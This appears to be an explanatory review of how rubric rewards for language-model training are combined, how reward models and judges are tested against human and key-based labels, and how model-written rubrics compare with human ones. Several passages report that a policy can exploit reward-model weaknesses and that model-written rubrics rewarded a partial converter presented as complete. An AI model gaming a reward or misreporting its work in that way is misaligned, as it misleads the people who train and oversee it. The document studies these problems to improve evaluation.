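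One remedy is a veto, as in *CARE* (2026), which multiplies the reward by zero if the answer breaks any hard constraint. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead groups related criteria and awards a group's combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, make some criteria depend on others. For example, an answer shouldn't earn full credit for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong.

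Lv and colleagues reduce the credit for a dependent criterion when its prerequisite may not hold, instead of always removing it. If the judge assigns probability q to the prerequisite holding, the dependent criterion keeps a share q + (1 − q)λ of its credit, where λ is the share it would keep if the prerequisite certainly failed. They set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion applies only under some condition. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice.

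The table shows how each rule would affect the three blockchain answers. One group contains accuracy and no investment advice, and the other contains plain language and the analogy. In the last row, accuracy is a strong prerequisite for the analogy, so C keeps only 0.14 of the analogy's 0.7.

| Rule | Rewards for A, B, C | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.81, 0.72, 0.72 | +1.41, −0.71, −0.71 |
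| Veto on accuracy | 0.81, 0.72, 0 | +0.82, +0.59, −1.41 |
| All-or-nothing groups | 0.53, 0.53, 0.47 | +0.71, +0.71, −1.41 |
| Analogy depends on accuracy | 0.81, 0.72, 0.57 | +1.08, +0.24, −1.33 |

All three alternatives rank the false answer last, but they also make B's result positive, so training now encourages an explanation full of jargon. This happens because GRPO compares each answer only with the others in its group, and B scores well next to C. The groups also make B tie with A, because A loses its credit for plain language by missing the analogy.

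A veto also requires choosing carefully which criteria trigger it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero when an answer fails any essential criterion. Plain language is also an essential criterion in the blockchain rubric, so B and C would both get zero and tie again.

Vetoes also magnify the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marked A as inaccurate, the weighted sum would fall from 0.81 to 0.53, but a veto would reduce the reward to zero. This may explain why strict gating did worse than a plain sum in Lv and colleagues' experiments. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 66.4 across three benchmarks after training with the sum, 64.0 with strict gating and 72.6 with their softer rule. The ordering was the same for a second model.

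Strict rules sometimes do better than a weighted sum, however. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training a 4-billion-parameter model on the weighted sum reduced its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Putting the same criteria into all-or-nothing groups, with their wording unchanged, recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. The full method, which rewrites each group as one description with a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8. That is still well below the untrained model, although that model's answers covered fewer of the rubric's criteria.

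### What a weight actually controls

If the judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no, a criterion's influence also depends on how decisively the judge scores it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. The criterion's influence is its weight times its gain. Suppose investment advice has a weight of 0.9 and accuracy has a weight of 1.0. If the judge spots investment advice easily, with a gain of 0.9, but is hesitant about accuracy, with a gain of 0.3, then investment advice has an influence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while accuracy has an influence of only 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30 despite its larger weight.

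In one test, equalising the gains lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the correction used the true labels. This is partly because amplifying a weak signal also amplifies its noise. Rounding the original scores to yes or no was far worse, at 31.4%, because it leaves many answers tied. The paper's solution keeps the graded scores but limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers.

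Yazdani and colleagues break ties with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They treat each criterion as a test question and assume that an answer of quality z meets it with probability

P = Φ(a(z − b)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the criterion's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the request and the criterion. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts, after allowing for a prior assumption that extreme qualities are rare.

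Suppose two answers each fail one of five equally weighted criteria, and the criteria differ only in difficulty. A weighted sum gives both answers a reward of 0.8. The item response model gives a lower reward to the answer that failed the easiest criterion, because a good answer would rarely fail it.

This can separate B from C, but it may rank them in the wrong order. If accuracy is easy for the policy and plain language is hard, C's failure is more surprising, so C ends up below B. If accuracy is harder, C can end up above B. Difficulty measures how often answers fail a criterion, not how much the failure matters to the reader. Yazdani and colleagues limit the method to rubrics whose criteria all reflect one quality. A fluent but false explanation is hard to fit into that model because it scores high on readability and low on accuracy.

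Compared with the weighted sum, the method raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B, but the changes for two other models were −0.2 and +0.1 points, with one training run each. Its clearer benefit may be that it needs less judging. On Qwen3.5-4B, it judged only the most informative half of the criteria and came within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full judging.

### Writing criteria that work

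A badly written rubric can rank answers wrongly whichever formula combines its criteria. Suppose the blockchain rubric also included "uses everyday words", with a weight of 1.0. This nearly repeats the criterion about jargon, so B would fail both and score 2.6/4.6 = 0.57. C, the false answer, would score 3.6/4.6 = 0.78, higher than the jargon-filled B.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a judge for agents that carry out tasks on websites. Their rules for rubrics include avoiding overlap between criteria and writing the rubric before the judge sees what the agent did. When a single model call both wrote and applied the rubric, the model tended to choose lenient criteria that the agent had already met. Methods that learn from weak or rejected answers can still follow the second rule if they fix the rubric before the judge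 sees the answers it will score.

Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if those are sold out, the rubric needs a criterion for each case. The judge leaves the criterion that doesn't apply out of both the points earned and the points available.

Another rule is that a judge shouldn't deduct points more than once for the same mistake. In one task, an agent had to find which member of two bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The judge deducted points for that choice but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. This seems to contradict Lv and colleagues, who would reduce the credit for a step that depends on a false one. But Rosset and colleagues separately record whether the user got what they asked for, so crediting a sensible later step doesn't make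 a failed task count as a success. Lv and colleagues' rule makes more sense when a rubric produces only one reward, because there is no separate record of success.

Rosset and colleagues measured their judge's agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. During development, kappa rose from near 0 to about 0.7. They attribute roughly half the gain to rubric design, though they call this evidence anecdotal. On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, kappa was 0.58, about the same as between the annotators. Two older judges using the same language model reached 0.36 and 0.31. The new judge passed only 8% of failed runs, compared with 28% and 26% for the older judges, but it also rejected 31% of successful ones. The systems also differ in how they select screenshots, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rubrics.

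Rosset and colleagues forbid "phantom criteria", which are criteria about information the user didn't request. They added the rule because an early rubric, for a task that involved finding a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its artists on Spotify, also required ticket details and links, so agents that had done everything the user wanted lost points. The rule is harder to apply to open-ended requests. Applied strictly, it would remove "free of jargon" from the blockchain rubric, because the user never mentioned jargon. But "free of jargon" isn't a phantom criterion, because the explanation fails if it uses jargon. The everyday analogy is more doubtful, since a clear explanation might not need one, and in that case the rubric shouldn't have taken 0.7 points from answer A.

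## How is a reward model tested with and without an answer key?

A reward doesn't show whether the judge that gave it was right, so developers test judges and reward models on answers whose quality they have established another way. They can use the answer key for the competition problem, but somebody has to decide which explanation is better for the blockchain request, and another person might disagree.

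The tester can have an answer key that the judge doesn't see. In most of the tests below, the judge sees only the request and the answers, as a reward model does in RLHF, and the tester uses the key to mark the judge's choices. In VerifyBench, by contrast, the judge reads the reference answer and checks whether another answer matches it.

### Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N selection

The basic test shows a reward model pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the better answer, so guessing scores 50%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines a more general version called ranking accuracy. Each test item has one good answer, y⁺, and K worse ones, and a reward model r passes if

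r(y⁺) > max(r(y₁⁻), …, r(y_K⁻)).

Pairwise accuracy is the case where K, the number of worse answers, is 1. With three worse answers, guessing scores only 25%, and the same judge also scores lower. For example, if a judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a strength of 4 for the good answer and 1 for each bad one, the judge picks the good answer in 4/5 = 80% of pairs but only 4/7 = 57% of four-way choices.

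Best-of-N selection tests a reward model in use. A policy writes N answers to a request, the reward model picks the one with the highest score, and the tester checks how good that answer is. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, eight independent attempts will include at least one right answer 83% of the time. A perfect reward model would reach 83%, and a random choice would reach 20%. More attempts also raise the chance that the reward model scores a bad answer too highly. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tried up to 32 attempts and saw this on Python problems, where many reward models' selections eventually got worse as the number of attempts grew.

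### Labels from an answer key

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has one half for correctness and one for human preference. The correctness half uses questions from five existing tests that a program can mark: MMLU Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP Plus (Python) and IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints). Four language models wrote 32 answers to each question they were given. The researchers dropped most questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, partly because a rare right answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess. That left 2,555 sets of 32 answers. For the pairwise test, they drew five pairs from each set, each with one right and one wrong answer.

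The same model wrote both answers in a pair, so a judge can't succeed by recognising a stronger model's style. The model also made the mistakes naturally. Other benchmarks create the worse answer by damaging a good one, which Frick and colleagues argue gives a biased picture of what errors look like.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a best-of-four test with 1,865 requests, about 70% of them previously unseen and from real users. The labelling method varies across its six parts. The table shows the percentage scores of the reward model with the highest average and of a general model used as a judge.

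| Part | Source of the labels | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | Checking programs | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Factuality | Agreement between two language models | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Safety | Rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | Worse answers written to a slightly altered request | 98.4 | 80.5 |
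| Ties | Manual check | 81.2 | 81.1 |

The precise instructions include constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". A program can check this instantly, but a language model can easily miss one "u" in a long answer.

The ties part covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the scores of the right answers close together. An ordinary pairwise test can't measure the second property because each pair has only one right answer. Close scores matter in training because a reward model that scored "red" above "green" would train the policy to always answer "red".

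### Labels from people and from other models

The human half of PPE has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes came from 6,120 people. Each vote compares whole answers, so it doesn't show which qualities made the user prefer one.

HealthBench, the medical benchmark with rubrics by clinicians, also has a set for testing graders on single criteria. It contains 29,511 items, and two to five physicians judged whether the answer in each item met a criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of medical language models, reran this test with Gemma-4-31B as the judge. Gemma's macro-F1 against the physicians' verdicts was 0.698, while physicians scored 0.672 when compared with the others who had judged the same item. Gemma's higher score doesn't mean that it knows more medicine. Individual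 physicians sometimes depart from the consensus, so a judge that predicts the most common verdict can match physicians better than they match each other.

The test covers only HealthBench's 34 broad consensus criteria, but most HealthBench criteria are specific to one conversation. Judges can disagree widely on the full benchmark. *MeditronFO* had two judges grade the same answers from one model, and Gemma-4-31B gave them 59.9% while Qwen3-30B-A3B gave them 69.3%. GRPO would cancel leniency that was the same for every answer, but leniency that varies between criteria can change which answer scores higher. Gemma's scores for that model were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark than those OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the judge, but 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria.

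*RubricEval* also tests verdicts on single criteria, but most of its 3,486 labels come from language models. The researchers kept only the criteria on which four judges disagreed, and the judges then reassessed these one at a time. Verdicts that were unanimous in this second round became the easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' explanations, and the verdicts on which both models agreed became the hard set.

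On the easy set, the best judges reached about 90% balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on met and unmet criteria. On the hard set, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, GPT-5.1 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. o3's score is hard to interpret because o3 helped decide the labels. In a development test, this kind of arbitration matched human verdicts on 85.4% of disputed criteria. A judge that always agreed with people might therefore score only about 85% on the hard set, about the same as o3.

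### Do scores fall where no key exists?

PPE allows a fairly direct comparison because it tests the same judges on both correctness and human preference. Athene-RM-70B, a reward model, chose the right answer in 69% of the correctness pairs and the answer people preferred in 67% of the pairs with hard requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge, scored 68% and 67%. These are 2024 models, but correctness pairs remained difficult for later ones. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reported 69.7% for its 4-billion-parameter judge, or 75.0% when averaging four evaluations.

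A baseline that picks the longer answer scored 60% on the human pairs, 46% on the correctness pairs and 31% on the Python pairs. So a judge can learn from votes that people tend to choose longer answers, but this doesn't help it find correct ones.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on long answers. In one task, the judges decided whether the final answer in a long piece of reasoning was correct, with or without the reference answer. In another, they chose the better of two pieces of creative writing. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

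| Judge | Correctness, reference hidden | Correctness, reference shown | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9 | 82.3 | 52.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.7 | 82.3 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8 | 89.2 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2 | 82.9 | 58.8 |

With the reference answer hidden, GPT-5.2 was much better at judging correctness than at judging writing, Qwen3-Max was better at judging writing, and the other two judges did about equally well at both. All four judged correctness much better when they could see the reference, so a task that has an answer key can still be hard to judge when the key is hidden.

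Comparisons within a single benchmark also show no consistent fall in accuracy when there is no answer key. In *RewardBench 2*, both models in the table scored lowest on the items labelled by programs. In *RubricEval*, gpt-oss-120b was right on 86.6% of limits on quantity, which a program could often check, and 87.0% of criteria about style and tone. The figures were 88.6% and 79.0% for o3-mini, and 68.7% and 79.0% for GPT-4o. Difficulty seems to depend more on how obvious the flaw is, and on whether the judge could work out the right answer itself, than on whether a key exists.

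### The ceiling on a human-labelled test

A score against human labels also has a different meaning from a score against a key, because the labels contain mistakes. Suppose two raters agree on 73% of pairs. Assume that every pair has a better answer, that each rater finds it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, which gives p = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.84.

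Each rater is right about 84% of the time, so a perfect judge would match only about 84% of one rater's labels. A judge as accurate as the raters would score 73%. A judge that scored 67% against these labels would be right about 75% of the time if its errors were also independent. That judge could be better than one that scored 69% against a reliable key.

But raters' errors often aren't independent. Suppose both raters wrongly prefer the longer answer on 5% of pairs and make independent errors on the rest. If they still agree on 73% of pairs overall, each is right only about 79% of the time, and a perfect judge would score 79% against one rater's labels. A judge that also wrongly preferred the longer answer on those 5% of pairs, but was right on the rest, would score 84%, so the test would rank it above the perfect judge.

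The calculation means something else if raters differ in their values. Suppose nobody makes errors, but 84% of readers want a short explanation of blockchain and 16% want a thorough one. Two random readers still agree 73% of the time, and a judge that always chooses the short explanation still scores 84%. But the 16% aren't wrong, so the score measures how often the judge agrees with the majority. Collecting more votes would correct random errors, but here it would only estimate the majority's size more precisely. The 84% is also no longer a ceiling, because a judge given each reader's preference could match every label.

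Reviewers can disagree because one of them has missed something or because they value different qualities. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded AI safety researchers discussing why they had scored research proposals differently. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. In 21%, the researchers put different weight on qualities such as importance and novelty. In another 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which later experiments might settle.

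### Three ways to validate a judge without a key

Developers can have several people rate the same answers, then check whether the judge agrees with them as much as they agree with each other. This shows whether the judge could stand in for another rater, but people can agree because they share a bias. Test builders can also raise agreement by discarding disputed cases, as RubricBench's reviewers did with subjective criteria. The test is then a poor measure of how the judge handles the cases that are hardest to judge.

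Another test compares the judge's choices with a later outcome that the judge couldn't have seen. *IdeaTaste* (2026) checks how well language-model agents anticipate the problems and methods in papers released after a cutoff date. Such an outcome doesn't depend on raters hired for the test, but it may not measure quality. *IdeaTaste* treats the later papers as a record of what the research community chose to pursue, so a valuable idea that nobody took up counts as a miss. To address this, experts also compared unmatched proposals without knowing their source. They rated the AI proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers. This comparison again relies on human judgement.

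Developers can also deliberately create answers that differ in quality. For its factuality part, *RewardBench 2* instructed models to insert subtle errors into some of the answers. Those answers are probably worse, but the instruction can fail, so two language models also checked the results. The main weakness of this method is that it covers only the flaws somebody thought to insert, which may be easier to spot than natural ones. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 98.4% on the benchmark's focus part, which shows that it can recognise an answer to a slightly different request. The score is much weaker evidence that it can choose between two sensible answers to the right request.

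### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* tests whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research, which have no answer key and could take years to produce results. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

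Before the discussions, researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. After the discussions, when a researcher marked a judgement as strongly confident, researchers from the other pair agreed with it 68% of the time. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with 77% of these labels, and with 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

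The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the weakest about 41%. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. Some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, which makes the results even less certain. Baig and colleagues report that every other model scored within two standard deviations of chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best at the time on general tests of AI agents.

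Some of the failure seems to come from how models interpret the task. The instructions told both the models and the researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models' explanations often relied on this anyway. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. On the 74 pairs from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, closer to the human figure. Baig and colleagues also found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

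The human labels may be weak too. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that the models couldn't search the web. Ten minutes is enough to notice an unclear plan but probably not to find out whether someone has already tried it. A model could therefore lose points for a correct judgment that the researchers had no time to check.

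### Checking agents' files

Experts can agree much more often when they judge narrow criteria, even for complicated work. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks in which an agent had to produce files such as spreadsheets and presentations. Two bankers independently decided whether the agent's files met each criterion, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The bankers agreed 92.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. By the ceiling calculation, each would be right about 96% of the time, compared with about 62% for the researchers in *TASTE* before their discussions.

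The agents met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge that approved everything would be 66.3% accurate without finding any faults. The study therefore uses F1 on the unmet criteria, which combines the share of real faults that the judge finds with the share of its reported faults that are real. A judge that approved everything would have an F1 of zero.

A judge also needs access to the right evidence. If a criterion requires a spreadsheet's totals to update when an assumption changes, the judge has to inspect the formulas, because a text copy might show the right totals even if the agent had entered them as fixed numbers. One existing system reads only the log of the agent's actions, and another reads text it extracts from the changed files. Dücker and colleagues built a judge called Gandalf that opens the original files, runs code and chooses what to inspect for each criterion.

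With Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, Gandalf reached an F1 of 0.864, slightly above the strongest existing system's 0.852, at a fifth of the cost. With GPT-5.4 models, Gandalf's advantage was more than 0.12. Gandalf also receives written guidance on banking conventions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of opening the files. Because the bankers judged only whether the files met the listed criteria, their high agreement doesn't show that the lists covered everything a client would care about.

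### Why a high score doesn't guarantee good training

Malik and colleagues compared *RewardBench 2* scores with how well reward models performed in two uses. In one, best-of-N selection, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from the same policy. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

Benchmark scores predicted the results of RLHF much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a Tulu 3 policy with PPO. The lowest-scoring reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. The worst drops came when the reward model had started from a different model than the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of Tulu. Results also suffered when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts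 than the PPO run used. They conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF results.

This difference makes sense because best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. RLHF keeps shifting the policy towards higher-scoring answers, so it can start producing answers unlike any in the benchmark. A reward model that shares the policy's origins was probably trained on more text like the policy's and may score it more reliably.

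Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that this is too coarse because reward errors affect training in different ways. As with outcome checks, overrating a bad answer matters most when the policy can learn to write it. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the variance of a reward model's scores affects RLHF too.

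Frick and colleagues tested whether a reward model's benchmark scores predict how well it trains a policy. They had nine reward models choose among the same policy's answers, trained a copy of the policy on each model's choices, and collected 12,190 human votes on the results in Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on PPE's human pairs predicted the votes better than accuracy on its correctness pairs. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted them better than its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weakness. Higher accuracy didn't always produce a better policy. InternLM2-20B scored 63% on the correctness pairs and InternLM2-7B scored 60%, but the policy trained with the smaller model was rated 1204, against 1173 for the other and 1178 for the policy before this training. Nine reward models are too few to show precisely how well any benchmark score predicts training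 results.

A test's format can also hide practical problems. Hu and colleagues point out that many judges are designed to compare two answers, while GRPO needs a score for every answer in a group. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judgements instead of eight. Judges that write new criteria for each answer may also hold answers to the same request to different standards. Qwen3-Max scored 78.8% on *RewardBench 2* when it wrote criteria separately for each answer and 79.8% when it wrote them once from the request and applied them to all four answers.

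## Can a model write down the criteria that people leave unstated?

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still choose the worse answer if the rubric leaves out what matters most. Developers mostly use models to write training rubrics, so the models have to infer unstated requirements, such as avoiding jargon in an explanation for grandparents. The evidence so far suggests that models write many reasonable criteria but often miss the ones that determine which of two answers is better.

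### One judge, three rubrics

Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench to compare rubrics written by models with those written by people. It has 1,147 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, drawn from existing collections that include PPE and RewardBench 2. About a third of the requests are general chat, and the rest cover coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety. Annotators wrote the human rubrics after seeing only the requests, not the answers. Most of these rubrics have four to six yes/no questions. For a request to plan a walking tour for elderly people, for example, an annotator would require rest breaks and accessible routes, although the request mentions neither.

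Each judge then compared the same answers without a rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human rubric. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each judge chose the better answer. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
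| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The difference between the last two columns is the rubric gap, the accuracy a judge loses when a model writes the rubric instead of a person. The gap ranges from 22 to 28 points and is nearly as large for stronger models as for weaker ones. Six of the seven judges gained only 1.6 to 6.5 points from writing their own rubrics. DeepSeek gained 19, but it started well below chance.

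A smaller test on 100 of the pairs measured the effects of the rubric and the judge separately. With human rubrics, people chose the better answer 92% of the time and Gemini 83%. With rubrics written by Gemini, people scored 61% and Gemini 54%. Changing the rubric therefore changed accuracy by about 30 points, compared with 7 to 9 for changing the judge. Gemini's rubrics probably misled people, because the labels they were trying to match are themselves human preferences, but this isn't certain, since nobody tested people without a rubric.

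### What the models' rubrics missed

One user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a database with its own query language. No program of reasonable size could do this. The human-written rubric required the answer to say so and to define which queries it would support. The model's rubric required the code to handle "all cases" and to use a specific software library and design pattern, neither of which the user had mentioned. It therefore favoured a partial converter presented as complete over an answer that stated its limits.

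Another user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required a clarifying question about the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so a response that used an assumed rate of 3% scored higher than one that included the question.

In both cases the model made a checklist from the literal request and overlooked a problem with the request itself. This is especially damaging on safety, because when a model should refuse a request, a rubric that lists the requested details rewards the answer that provides them. Gemini-3-Flash was right on 91.3% of the safety pairs with human rubrics but only 25.3% with its own. A score that far below 50% means that its own rubrics tended to favour the wrong answer.

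Zhang and colleagues also measured how much model-written rubrics overlapped with human ones. Five methods of writing rubrics with a model recovered between 26.3% and 53.8% of the human criteria. Between 54.1% and 76.2% of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubric. CheckEval, which recovered the most, starts from general criteria that people chose.

Using more computing power didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. After two rounds of revision, GPT-4o-mini went from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini from 58.0% to 58.2%. But Gemini reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from the human rubric, and 85.3% with up to eight.

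The test with two criteria used only a third to a half of a typical human rubric. With the prompt it used to write its own rubrics, Gemini recovered a similar share, 47.5%, in the overlap test, but its accuracy was 17 points lower than with the two criteria. Missing criteria therefore can't be the whole problem. The models' extra criteria may lead the judge to the wrong answer, or the models may mainly recover obvious criteria that both answers already meet.

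### How much of the gap is real?

The absolute scores aren't typical of ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that were likely to mislead a judge. They kept a pair if the request was complex, if the worse answer looked better on the surface, or if judge models made several reasoning errors. The worse answer counted as looking better if it was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, had neater formatting, or sounded more confident. A judge without a rubric would score higher on ordinary pairs, and the gap would probably be smaller. Selecting pairs that models reason about badly may also have hurt the models' rubrics more than the human ones.

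The overlap figures make the models' rubrics look worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues describe every unmatched criterion as hallucinated, but a model's criterion only counts as a match if it accepts and rejects essentially the same answers as a human one. If the human rubric for the blockchain request had "avoids technical jargon" and the model wrote "suits a complete beginner", the model's criterion would probably count as hallucinated, as would any sensible requirement that the annotators hadn't thought of or had left out as inessential. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary individual criteria were, it put 17.9% of the models' criteria and 10.1% of the human ones in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements. Most of the unmatched criteria were evidently neither irrelevant nor invented, at least by another model's ratings.

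The human rubrics also went through checks that the models' rubrics did not. The senior reviewer checked for consensus, and the team spot-checked the criteria against other answers to make sure they separated good from bad. The people who wrote the rubrics may also share assumptions with the people who chose the better answers. In the savings question, for example, some users would prefer an answer that assumes 3%, states the assumption and gives a figure. The human rubric penalises any calculation from a guessed rate, and the label happens to agree. Part of the gap may therefore come from the rubric writers' knowledge of what annotators like. A developer who wants to satisfy similar people would still want a rubric to include that knowledge.

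These objections could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The gap is above 20 points in every model, and people's accuracy was also poor when they had to use Gemini's criteria.

### Mistakes with a good rubric

Even with human rubrics, most judges were wrong on about 15% to 18% of pairs. Some of those pairs are probably ambiguous, since people also missed 8% in the smaller test. But the judges' explanations contain clear mistakes. One rubric required a complete replacement for a function in a program. The judge correctly marked the second answer as failing this requirement, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another case, the judge counted how many criteria each answer met, although people considered some criteria more important than others.

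Judges also had trouble when the rubric didn't determine which answer was better. When two answers about drinking water met every criterion, one judge invented an extra criterion to break the tie. On the SQL request, a judge preferred an answer because its code compiled, even though the part meant to do the conversion was only comments.

A fixed formula would prevent the first kind of mistake, because the judge reached the right verdict on the criterion but didn't use it in its final choice. The formula would need weights or vetoes that reflect people's priorities, which the human rubrics in RubricBench don't include.

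### When a rubric helps and when it misleads

Kawabata and Sugawara measured how much individual rubrics vary, which the averages in RubricBench don't show. They used two 8-billion-parameter judges, one based on Tulu 3 and one on Qwen3, and difficult pairs of answers in which the worse answer had the more attractive style. The model that wrote the rubrics saw both answers as well as the request, which made its task easier than in RubricBench.

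Most rubrics barely changed the probability that the judge assigned to the better answer. The judges may have ignored the rubrics, or the rubrics may have been mediocre. To find out, the researchers had GPT-5 rate five rubrics for each pair and selected 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one bad one. The Qwen3 judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 62.4% with a random one, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. The Tulu judge went from 50.3% without a rubric to 58.5% with a good one and 39.6% with a bad one. The judges therefore do respond to rubrics, and a bad rubric can make them less accurate than they are without one.

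However, the 74.7% is somewhat inflated. GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so favouring the right answer was part of what made a rubric "good". Rubrics can't be selected this way for a new pair whose better answer is unknown.

Kawabata and Sugawara's method, C2, trains a model to write helpful rubrics and a judge to ignore misleading ones. The training data consists only of pairs in which the better answer is known. First, the untrained model judges a pair without a rubric, which gives a margin

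m₀ = log P(better answer) − log P(worse answer).

The margin is positive when the model favours the right answer. The model then writes 16 rubrics and judges the pair again with each one, which gives a new margin m(r) for each rubric r. The rubric is labelled

- helpful if m(r) > max(0, m₀)
- misleading if m(r) < min(0, m₀).

Suppose the model gives the better answer a probability of 60% without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the verdict is still right. If the model starts at 30%, a rubric that raises the probability to 45% isn't helpful, because the verdict is still wrong.

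C2 keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair and discards pairs that don't have both. Of 5,000 pairs, 4,903 had both kinds of rubric with Tulu and 4,648 with Qwen3. So each model could nearly always write one rubric that led it to the right verdict and another that led it to the wrong one. This may help to explain why sampling more rubrics didn't raise accuracy in RubricBench, since a helpful rubric is useless unless something can identify it. A helpful rubric also doesn't prove insight, because some of 16 varied rubrics might favour the right answer by luck.

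The rubric writer then learns from these examples through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred output in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The judge learns through GRPO, with separate rewards for choosing the better answer, recognising whether the rubric is helpful or misleading, and following the required format. When C2 evaluates a new pair of answers, the judge first classifies the rubric. If it classifies the rubric as misleading, it judges the pair again without the rubric.

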